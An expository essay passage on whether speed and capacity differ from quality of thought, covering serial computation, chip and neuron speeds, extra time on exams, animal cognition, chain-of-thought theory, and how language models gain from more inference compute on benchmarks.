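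With a fixed number hundreds of digits long, someone could set a task that takes one mind a thousand hours of repeated squaring. A thousand copies that stopped after an hour would all have calculated the same first thousandth of the sequence. A single mind running a thousand times faster would finish in that hour. Anyone who knows the fixed number's factors (43 and 47 if the number is 2,021) can use a shortcut. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut that works without the factors, or proved that none exists.

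Addition is easy to divide among many people. One person needs 1,023 additions to sum 1,024 numbers, but a team of 512 can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. Sandberg contrasts this with calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another, where each step depends on the one before.

The longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another, which computer scientists call the critical path, limits how much time extra copies of a mind can save. Suppose fifty hours of a thousand-hour task form such a chain, and copies can divide the rest freely. A thousand copies would take about 51 hours, and a million would still take fifty. A single mind running a thousand times faster would take one hour, because the speed-up shortens the chain as well.

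Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making are inherently serial in this way, and that current AI designs have fundamental trouble with them because they favour parallel work. They include even diffusion models, which produce a result by refining a rough draft in many successive rounds. Computer scientists generally expect that inherently serial problems exist, but nobody has ruled out that parallel work could greatly speed up the solution of every problem that one computer can solve in a reasonable time.

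Science offers a rough comparison, since many more people now work on it at once. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. On this estimate, the total hardly rose despite there being thousands of times as many scientists. The commenter blamed poor organisation, because scientists cannot read or even notice most of each other's work.

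Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiment needed a flake on a surface with a few wires attached. Some years later, a publishable experiment needed a stack of perfect sheets with wires in exact positions. If each experiment builds on the one before, hiring more scientists will not speed up the sequence much. But lists of important advances may include only a limited number of entries per decade, in which case the fall is weak evidence about science itself.

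### Whether better thinking is only faster thinking

Some people argue that a quality superintelligence would just be a very fast one. They reason that if a machine's thinking is a program, a person with a pencil, enough paper and unlimited time could follow it and produce every answer that the machine produces.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a leading language model of the time did between 100 billion and a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one token, a fragment of a word. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need between 3,200 and 32,000 years to do the same, and at a rate of one mistake per million operations would make at least 100,000 mistakes.

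She could do each operation three times and accept the majority answer. If her mistakes were independent, this would cut the expected number over the 100 billion operations to less than one. But if she believed that seven eights are 54, she would get the same wrong answer every time.

None of this refutes the argument, which is about what is possible in principle. But as with Deutsch's claim about brains, being able to run a program does not mean being able to find it, and she gets the right answers only because someone else found the method.

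Doubling a mind's speed halves the time for every task that involves no waiting, while a better method may shorten a few tasks enormously and do nothing for most. Sandberg mentions the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. For N measurements, the direct method takes about N² steps and the fast one about N log N. Using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, this makes the fast method about 100 times quicker for a thousand measurements, 50,000 times quicker for a million, and 33 million times quicker for a billion. No fixed speed-up would match those gains at every size, but the method doesn't help with other tasks, such as alphabetizing a list.

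Some improvements in method come suddenly. Suppose you have to divide a crowd between two rooms so as to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. Tossing a coin for each person separates half of those pairs on average. Until the mid-1990s, nobody knew a fast method that guaranteed much more than half of the best possible result. Then Michel Goemans and David Williamson found one that guarantees about 88% of it on average. Before that, anyone who needed 85% faced a search that could double in length with each extra person. With the new method, the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of people.

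One task may not be enough to tell speed from quality, because a good, timely answer could come from a good method or from a poor one running very fast. The difference shows up across many tasks of different sizes, because a speed-up divides all the thinking times by the same number and a better method does not. A fast mind might also use its time to find better methods, which is part of what Bostrom calls its indirect reach.

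The claim that quality is only speed is therefore true in principle for someone who already has the program. With limited resources, it fails on large enough problems, as with the pigeonhole proofs.

### Neurons and chips

Estimates of how fast a machine could think often start from hardware figures like Legg's. A chip that runs at two billion cycles a second is ten million times faster than a neuron that fires 200 times a second. *Superintelligence 5* reports the same ratio from Bostrom's book, along with his claim that signals could travel about two million times faster between a computer's parts than between neurons.

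The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* starts from the same ratio but assumes that matching one neuron firing takes a thousand transistor switches in a row, which reduces the speed advantage to a factor of 10,000.

That allowance covers only the signal a neuron sends, whose strength may change many times along its path, and not working out whether the neuron should fire. According to the supplement, there is no known agreed figure for how many transistors that would take, but it would be surprising if it took well over a thousand switches in a row. If it took another 9,000, the advantage would fall to a thousandfold. The supplement offers the estimate as a point about what is physically possible with the chips of 2025. It is plausible for that purpose, but it does not describe the speed of any existing AI.

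Existing chips spend much of their time waiting. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching data from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest between 200 and 350. Language models work mainly by multiplying large tables of numbers. Even a tiny multiplication takes about 4.5 millionths of a second, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 millionths. A model might do 200 of these large multiplications in a row for each token. That takes a fiftieth of a second, or 28 million ticks, so the model writes only about 50 tokens a second.

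Models released in 2026 do not necessarily write much faster than earlier ones. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens a second, and its fast mode would raise that to about 130. Fifty tokens is roughly twenty words, so the model writes about twenty times as fast as a quick typist, which is far less than ten million times.

The essay on clock speeds goes further and concludes that the models of its time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. It estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, enough to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But nobody can write 1,000 words a second, and the estimate compares amounts of arithmetic, not the time a chain of thought takes.

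An engineer who works on AI chips replied in the comments that cost is the main obstacle. A machine with a separate multiplier for each of a model's 175 billion connections would not have to share its parts between different jobs. The engineer calculated that such a machine could run one to two million times faster than a brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one of Nvidia's H100 chips.

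The essay's author objected that a single chip with enough multipliers for a brain-sized system would cover about two square kilometres. Even at the speed of light, a signal could cross it at most about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of smaller chips and pass the work from one to the next. The machine could then work on many thoughts at once, as a factory works on many cars, but each thought would still have to travel through the whole line of chips. Light travels only 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so, as Sandberg points out, very fast computation also has to be very small.

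Firing rate is a misleading measure of a brain's speed too. A person can recognise a face in about half a second, during which a neuron that fires 200 times a second fires at most a hundred times. So few successive firings are enough because a great many neurons work at once. Comparing neurons with chips by switching rate alone therefore ignores how much work happens at each step.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses take in at least a billion. They call the gap unexplained and ask why a brain needs billions of neurons to handle 10 bits a second. Part of the answer may be that counting bits of behaviour leaves out most of the thinking behind it. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and then chooses one of 35 legal moves has produced about five bits.

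## Evidence from people and animals on speed and capacity

An examiner cannot speed up a student's thinking but can give her more time. A student who gets 45 minutes for a 30-minute test can take as many mental steps as one who thinks 1.5 times as fast and gets the usual 30 minutes. According to the deadline formula, both can finish the same questions.

The match is exact only if the faster student also tires and forgets 1.5 times faster. If her thinking sped up but her memory faded at the normal rate, she could take more steps before she forgot a figure she had just worked out. If her tiredness depended only on how much time had passed, she would also be less tired at the end. Extra time provides neither benefit, so it may understate what faster thinking would do.

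### Extra time on tests

Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2003), in *Effect of Fewer Questions Per Section on SAT I Scores*, tested how extra time affects scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They kept each section at 30 minutes and removed questions, so no student had to concentrate for longer than another. Some students got 35 verbal questions, some 27 and some 23. The 23 questions in the shortest version also appeared in the other two, and they compared scores on only those questions. Students with the shortest version had about 78 seconds per question instead of 51. In maths, cutting 25 questions to 17 raised the time per question from 72 seconds to about 106.

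The experiment took place during real exams. Students knew that one section would not count, but not which one, so they had good reason to try hard throughout.

Extra time raised verbal scores by less than 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800, and maths scores by less than 30. Bridgeman (2012), in *Why Bother with Research When We Have Common Sense?*, puts the average maths gain at about 20 points, or two more correct answers on a 60-question test. Strong students gained more than weak ones, and those who scored 400 or lower gained nothing. In two of the four maths sections, extra time lowered the weaker students' scores. The hardest questions usually came near the end, and a wrong answer lost more marks than a blank, so students lost marks when the extra time let them reach those questions and they answered wrongly.

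Extra time therefore helped students who knew how to solve a question but had not reached it, and did little for those who did not know how. The experiment does not show whether a weak student could work out the method for herself if she had a thousand times as long.

The gain also depends on how tight the time limit is. Bridgeman and Cline (2004), in *Effects of Differentially Time-Consuming Tests on Computer-Adaptive Test Scores*, studied the GRE results of over 100,000 people applying to graduate school. About half would have had to guess on the last six questions of the analytical section to finish in time. Stronger candidates had to guess even more, probably because the computer gave them harder questions, which take longer.

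### Whether speed causes intelligence

People who react quickly tend to score higher on intelligence tests. *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability* cites an analysis of 172 studies that found an average correlation of −0.24 between response times and cognitive abilities, so response times account for about 6% of the variation in scores. Der and Deary (2017) found in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* that the strength of the link depends on age. They studied 2,196 people in the west of Scotland who were about 30, 50 or 69 years old.

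According to *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, the psychologist Arthur Jensen proposed that the speed of very simple mental operations contributes to general intelligence, meaning whatever makes people who do well on one ability test tend to do well on others. But some of the correlation between speed and reasoning scores may come from the tests. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* points out that many studies measure reasoning with a time limit. A quick person can reach more questions on such a test without being better at any of them.

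A rival theory is that reasoning depends mainly on working memory capacity, which is roughly how much a person can keep in mind while using it. The two theories are hard to separate. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* mentions an argument that speed increases this capacity, because people have to repeat things to themselves before they forget them, and those who repeat them faster can keep more in mind.

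The best way to find out whether speed causes intelligence is to change people's speed and see whether their intelligence scores change. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Faster, but not smarter*, using nicotine absorbed through the skin. Each of the 47 participants took the tests both with nicotine and with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. One task was to memorise a short list and say whether a given item had been on it. Nicotine made people answer faster and brought forward the P3, a brain wave that appears when people evaluate something they have just seen.

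The participants' intelligence scores did not change significantly. Schubert and colleagues conclude that some feature of the brain's structure may make people both quicker and more intelligent. Similarly, wide roads make both ambulances and buses faster, but giving an ambulance a better engine doesn't speed up the buses.

The title *Faster, but not smarter* is more definite than the evidence, which neither establishes nor rules out an effect of nicotine on intelligence scores. A conference abstract of the study, *Faster equals smarter?*, gives a p-value of 0.078 for these scores, so a difference at least that large would turn up about 8% of the time if nicotine had no effect. The estimated effect accounted for 5% of the variation in intelligence scores, compared with 8% for reaction times and 12% for the brain wave.

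Even if speed matters, its effect here should be small. On the SAT, 50% more time added less than 30 points. At that rate, if nicotine made people 5% faster, they would gain less than three points, which could easily go undetected in a study of 47 people.

Nicotine affects more than speed. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance*, which covers 41 placebo-controlled studies, found improvements in attention and memory as well as in response times. By contrast, Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* reports a Copenhagen experiment in which 24 non-smokers did worse on nicotine when the researcher measured accuracy instead of speed. Nicotine's other effects could hide a benefit of speed or be mistaken for one, so the Copenhagen experiment is modest evidence against Jensen's theory and little evidence of what a thousandfold speed-up would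 do.

### The case for a difference in kind

The differences between species are much larger than anything nicotine or extra time can produce. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that human minds differ in kind from those of all other living animals. Many animals can learn about relations they can see, such as one object being larger than another. But Penn and colleagues think only people can compare relations by the roles things play in them. Young children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, although a nest looks nothing like a kennel. If this is right, people have a reasoning mode that other animals lack.

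Animals can pass some tests that seem to require this ability. In one, an animal that sees the pair AA must choose BB and not CD, and one that sees EF must choose GH and not JJ. Apes can do this with pairs, and pigeons can do it when each display has sixteen items. But an animal could also succeed by judging how varied each display is and choosing the one that is about as varied as the first. Entropy, a measure of variety, is 0 for identical icons, 1 for two different icons and 4 for sixteen different icons.

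In one experiment, two baboons and two people learned the task with sixteen icons, and then the researchers cut the number to two. The people did about as well as before. So did the baboons when the two icons were the same, but when the icons were different, the baboons did no better than chance. We would expect this if the baboons were judging variety. Measured as entropy, variety is 0 bits for identical icons, 1 bit for two different icons and 4 bits for sixteen different icons, and 1 is harder to tell from 0 than 4 is.

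The best evidence that an ape can understand an analogy comes from a chimpanzee called Sarah. In 1981, researchers reported that she could tell that a padlock is to a key as a tin is to a tin-opener. She also did well on analogies between shapes, but later tests showed that she was only counting changes. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading, because each involved two changes. As of 2008, nobody had repeated the test with padlocks and tins, with Sarah or any other animal.

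### The case for a difference in capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi think people are unusual mainly because they can process more information (*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, 2024). They define capacity as how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time.

They argue that if people simply have more of an ability that other animals share, people should do better even on tasks that need no special human skill. One such task is learning that food is always under the odd one out of three objects. Six-year-old children took an average of 96 trials to get this right 90% of the time. Chimpanzees took 2,208 and monkeys 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. People can also remember sequences of up to about six positions, whereas baboons can remember three or four.

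A small difference in memory could have a large effect, because some patterns do not appear in short sequences. A learner who can hold only three letters of ABAB sees ABA, which gives no sign that AB repeats. An analogy has four terms, so it would not fit in that learner's memory either. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this idea with a computer model that looks for short rules behind sequences of symbols. With room for fewer than four or five items, the model could rarely find a rule shorter than the sequence, so it could only memorise the sequence.

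In another study, a child and a bonobo learned to use the same keyboard of symbols from early in life. During nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood more than he could say. He could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", which use the same words in different roles. He had more trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has simpler roles but more to remember. This suggests that memory limited him more than an inability to handle roles. But he might have learned only a narrow rule, such as that the container comes last.

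Some evidence fits the capacity theory less well. After a year of practice, chimpanzees recalled the positions of five numerals flashed for less than a second about as well as people did. With six numerals, chimpanzees scored 65% and people scored 80%, which is not a large gap for species whose achievements differ so much. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that people developed a new kind of symbolic thinking and that their brains then became smaller. That would count against a theory based on brain size, but Cantlon and Piantadosi put more weight on how densely neurons are packed, which fossil skulls do not show.

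### Speed, capacity or a new mode

The definition of capacity combines speed with storage, but most of the animal evidence is not about speed. Vinge's fast dog would still think like a dog, and a chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would still need 2,208 trials to learn the odd-one-out task.

Computation theory makes the same distinction. Suppose a machine has to check that a row of As is followed by an equal number of Bs. If its counter has three bits, it can count only to seven, however fast it runs. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a theorem that machines whose memory grows extremely slowly with the length of the input can recognise only patterns that a machine with fixed memory could also recognise.

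The answer matters for Jennings's ceiling, as the mouse example showed. Apes lack only capacity if Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, but they lack a mode of reasoning if Penn and colleagues are.

The two theories disagree less than they appear to. Penn and colleagues accept that human reasoning evolved gradually, and say there would be no gap if every creature that ever lived were still alive. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, thinks the gap seems so sharp only because our closest relatives are extinct. A difference in kind between living species could therefore have built up from many differences in degree.

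Both theories can also explain away results that seem to contradict them. Someone who believes in a special human mode can look for a simpler trick that would have let an animal pass a test, while someone who believes in capacity can say that an animal failed because the test needed more capacity than it had. To test that second claim, researchers would have to measure the animal's capacity beforehand, which Cantlon and Piantadosi admit is hard.

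A better test would vary the number of items separately from the kind of relation, and one existing experiment could be adapted for this. Chimpanzees watched someone hide a miniature can of soda in a scale model, then looked for a real can in the full-sized space. Six out of seven beat chance when the miniature hiding places looked like the real ones, but only two did when all the hiding places looked alike and the chimpanzees had to rely on position. Even those two may have memorised which spot in the model went with which real spot, because the four locations never changed.

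Penn and colleagues suggest moving the hiding places before every trial. Researchers could also start with only two places and leave the model in view, so that the chimpanzees had little to remember. If the chimpanzees still failed, a missing mode would be the more likely explanation. If they succeeded with two places but got steadily worse as the number rose, limited capacity would be more likely. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) suggests that animals may do badly at relational tasks because they have not had the early experiences that prepare children for them, so the chimpanzees would need plenty of training first.

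## Giving an unchanged language model more computation

Training fixes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. After that, a user can let the same model write more reasoning before it answers, or let it try the same problem many times. Computation used in this way is called inference compute. Researchers can therefore let a model think a thousand times longer while keeping almost everything else the same, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee trying to work out where a can is hidden.

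Giving an unchanged language model more computation is the closest available test of whether the same reasoning modes can achieve more with more steps. Like a student given extra time, the model takes more steps instead of taking the same ones faster. The test is imperfect, partly because the text a model writes also serves as memory that it can reread later. The models of 2026 have also been trained to reason at length, so their use of extra steps depends partly on that training.

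### Why written steps add power

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once and passes its results to the next, so a model with sixty layers goes through sixty stages of work before it produces its first token. A longer question increases the amount of work at each stage but not the number of stages.

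A language model can do more sequential computation by writing down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. After each token, it runs all its layers again with that token added to its input, so a result from the last layer can go back in at the first. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass, while writing T tokens raises the limit to T. A faster chip would not raise it, because a single pass would still have the same number of layers.

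What the model writes also matters. Li and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as the reasoning would have been, and did no better than when it answered immediately. Their theory explains why the dots didn't help, since a dot carries no result back to the first layer.

The benefit of written steps depends on how their number grows with the input length, n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out the main cases in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) list later refinements in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The table combines the results from both papers. A "shallow circuit" here has a fixed number of layers of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

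| Steps the model may write | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that shallow circuits can solve |
| About log n | Still only those |
| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly what an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |
| Unlimited | Everything that any Turing machine can solve |

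A transformer can imitate a Turing machine even though it has no tape. It writes a token for each step of the imitated machine, recording which symbol the machine wrote and which way its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to work out where the head is, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote at that point.

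These theorems concern idealised transformers, some with slightly altered parts. They show that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. The gain from writing about n steps also depends on shallow circuits being unable to solve certain problems, which is widely believed but unproven. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model for as many steps as the fourth row allows would probably be impractical.

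Still, a model that must answer at once is limited differently from a circuit without NOT gates. It has every operation these problems need, and the only obstacle is that it can't apply them enough times in a row. Letting it take more of the same steps therefore changes what it can do in principle, without adding a new mode of reasoning.

### Following a long series of swaps

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are in rooms 1, 2 and 3. Ann and Ben swap rooms, then Ben and Cara do. Ann is now in room 2, Ben in room 3 and Cara in room 1. If Ben and Cara had swapped first, Ann would be in room 3, Ben in room 1 and Cara in room 2. Where each person ends up depends on the order of the swaps, so it can't be worked out just by counting how often each pair swaps.

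One way to follow a long list of swaps is to go through it one swap at a time. A team could also combine the swaps in pairs, as in the addition example, taking ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. Either way, a longer list takes more rounds, while a model's number of layers stays the same. A shortcut with a fixed number of stages exists for four people or fewer, but computer scientists believe none exists for five.

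Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the same difficulty can arise when a model follows a computer program, or a chess game recorded only as the start and end square of each move. But *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) reports that transformers with enough training could track the pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy. The results are compatible because the theoretical limit is on handling lists of any length, and chess games are short.

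Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, the models usually got about 20% right, no better than picking one of the five objects at random. With written steps, they learned the task well. To test whether the intermediate results had helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the team trained other models on the same results but did not have them write the results down before answering. Those models still failed. But the team trained a separate model for each condition, so the experiment compares what different models can learn, not what one model can do with more steps.

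Lee (2026) kept the weights fixed in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*. He gave a model with 27 billion weights a series of rearrangements of five items and asked for the final order. With only two rearrangements and no visible reasoning, it was right in 3 of 100 tests, usually because it repeated the latest rearrangement as its answer. When the same model wrote out its steps, it did far better:

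| Rearrangements | Tests | Correct throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 96 |
| 4 | 100 | 99 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 50 | 50 |
| 32 | 50 | 50 |
| 64 | 25 | 23 |
| 128 | 8 | 6 |
| 256 | 4 | 1 |

The theorems do not explain the jump from 3 to 96, because a model with a fixed number of layers could easily have enough layers to combine two rearrangements. Lee warns that the theoretical limit does not show why a model fails on short inputs. Written steps seem to have helped this model do something that its layers could have done without them.

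The decline at the bottom of the table comes from occasional mistakes accumulating over many rearrangements. A model that handled each rearrangement correctly 99.5% of the time would complete 256 of them without a mistake about 28% of the time. One success in four tests is consistent with that rate, though four tests are too few to estimate an error rate.

Lee also tested ten models in November 2026 on lists of up to 1,000 room swaps among five people, with five lists of each length. At 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five lists by reasoning alone. Two other models solved four, one solved one, and four solved none. Nemotron-3-Ultra, one of those four, reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on every list without giving an answer.

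Sonnet typically wrote about 3,100 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,000 for 300 and 27,700 for 1,000. That is roughly 30 tokens per swap at every length, as one would expect if it followed the swaps one by one.

### Many attempts at one problem

Instead of writing one long answer, a model can write many separate ones. Suppose it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

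1 − (1 − p)^k

This is pass@k for a single problem, and a test's pass@k is the average over its problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. It rises to about 63% with a thousand attempts and reaches 95% with about 3,000.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is exactly 0, no number of attempts will help. Distinguishing p = 0 from a very small p takes a lot of computation, because a model with p = 0.001 still has a 37% chance of failing a thousand times in a row.

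The formula applies to each problem separately, not to a model's average score. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first in half of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average score is 25%. Putting 0.25 into the formula gives a pass@10 of 94%, but the true figure is just under 50%, because more attempts don't help with the second problem.

Real tests look more like this than like a set of problems that the model has an equal chance of solving. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, since overtaken by newer models, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved four of them both times. If every problem had been equally hard, the two runs would have shared less than one solved problem on average. The runs used different software around the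 model, so they were not exact repeats.

Extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the right one. A thief who tries every combination on a safe knows he has the right one when the door opens. If a model has a 0.1% chance of answering a history question correctly, a thousand attempts will probably include a correct answer, but a reader who picks one at random still has a 0.1% chance of being right. Choosing the most common answer helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

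An imperfect check can accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Of the thousand answers, it will accept about one that is right and ten that are wrong. An answer picked at random from those eleven will usually be wrong, though it is about ninety times more likely to be right than one picked without the check.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at repairing each of the real software faults in SWE-bench Lite. It repaired 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time repaired 43% with a single attempt. Brown and colleagues note that more attempts directly improve results in programming and formal proofs, where software can check each answer.

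Their figures also show how much problems differ in difficulty. If the model's chance of repairing each fault had been 15.9% per attempt, 250 attempts would have repaired practically all of them, but 44% remained. The share of problems solved often grew by a similar amount each time the number of attempts increased tenfold, so each further gain took about ten times as much computation as the one before.

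### Open problems at different budgets

In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on a set of research engineering tasks called RE-Bench. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agents. The experts therefore gained more from extra time than these agents did.

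Newer agents can use much longer runs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still unresolved in August 2026. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, so an accepted proof is almost certainly correct. Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

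Epoch AI also ran Astra many more times, often with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra resolved five of the 68 problems in at least one attempt. One of the three additional problems was Erdős's first, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections of numbers have the same total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, form one such set. Some sets of the same size have a slightly smaller largest number, such as 3, 5, 6 and 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could be smaller than in the powers of two by at most a fixed factor, and Astra disproved this.

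An accident in the main run allows a rough comparison of two budgets. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later counted only solutions that cost up to $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of the first problem. Astra therefore resolved two conjectures within the intended budget and three with nearly twice as much. It might have worked differently if it had been told its true budget.

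To show how success depended on spending, the table gives the number of attempts on each conjecture that succeeded at or below a given cost.

| Problem | Attempts | $100 | $200 | $300 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 548 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 571 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

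One successful attempt at problem 74 cost $47 and another cost $271, so luck made a large difference even with the same model. Astra would have seemed mediocre at this problem with a budget of $100, but it solved it every time with $300. The most expensive success, the second disproof of problem 1, cost $1,384 and took 84 hours. Some failed attempts had budgets below $1,500, so the last columns may understate what Astra would achieve with that amount.

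All these attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch puts the main run at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at $300 each, but at the true prices it must have cost about $37,000. Spending about six times that amount raised the number of resolved conjectures only from three to five.

Astra attempted 56 of the other 63 conjectures two to five times each and failed in all 172 attempts. If every attempt had had a 10% chance of success, the odds against failing all 172 would have been many millions to one. With a 1% chance, it would still have happened about 18% of the time. The failures therefore show that most of these problems were very hard for Astra at these budgets, but not that it would never solve them.

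The extra attempts changed the budget, the number of attempts and sometimes the agent's set-up, so we can't tell from them which change mattered most. Astra also had tools throughout, including a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that future work measure separately how results grow with the budget per attempt and with the number of attempts.

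By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The 17 include at least twelve that Astra had not resolved in Epoch's runs. Epoch did not run these other attempts, so they do not show how many more Astra would have solved with a larger budget.

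### When longer reasoning does not help

More steps can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. The researchers built these tasks to provoke such failures, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, so the study doesn't show that longer reasoning usually makes answers worse.

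The study also tested models on older tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning caused little decline on these tasks, so making a model bigger and letting it think longer seem to cause different mistakes.

A model reads what it has already written, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. The deadline formula leaves this out because it assumes that a reasoner with more time can always finish at least as many tasks. Some of the weaker SAT students also did worse with extra time, but this was because they reached questions they could not answer.

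*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compares models that wrote long chains of thought with similar models that did not, using puzzles that become harder as pieces are added, such as disks to move or blocks to stack. On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Long reasoning helped on medium puzzles. Both kinds of model scored zero on the hardest puzzles, though the reasoning models reached a higher difficulty before failing completely. One comparison was between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which have different weights, so differences in their results may not be due to the extra steps alone.

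*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the experiment did not separate reasoning from "typing". It argues that models reached limits on how much they could write, that some puzzles had no solution, and that a long solution does not make a puzzle hard to understand.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows why the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, she moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the nine on top of it. She moves the nine the same way, so the method works for any number of disks. But n disks take 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. At ten tokens a move, listing the moves for fifteen disks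 would take more than 300,000 tokens.

A small error rate would have a similar effect even without a limit on how much the model could write. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would complete ten disks without a mistake about 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time. For fifteen disks, its chance would be practically zero. A sudden collapse to zero can come from a small, steady error rate, although the scores alone are not enough to establish that it did.

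These objections weaken the case for a fundamental limit on reasoning, but the models did fail at the task they were given. Someone who needs a correct list of 32,767 moves gains little from a model that can only describe how to produce one. The results are also old. By late 2026, some models in Lee's experiment could reliably follow a thousand swaps, while others still reached their output limit.

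### Memory and tools instead of more steps

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, as 62.7% and 99.9%. The same model played the same private games for both scores, but with a different harness, the software that shows the model each game, passes on its moves and keeps a record of what has happened. The gap between the scores comes from this change of harness, though it appears to show an enormous gain from extra computation.

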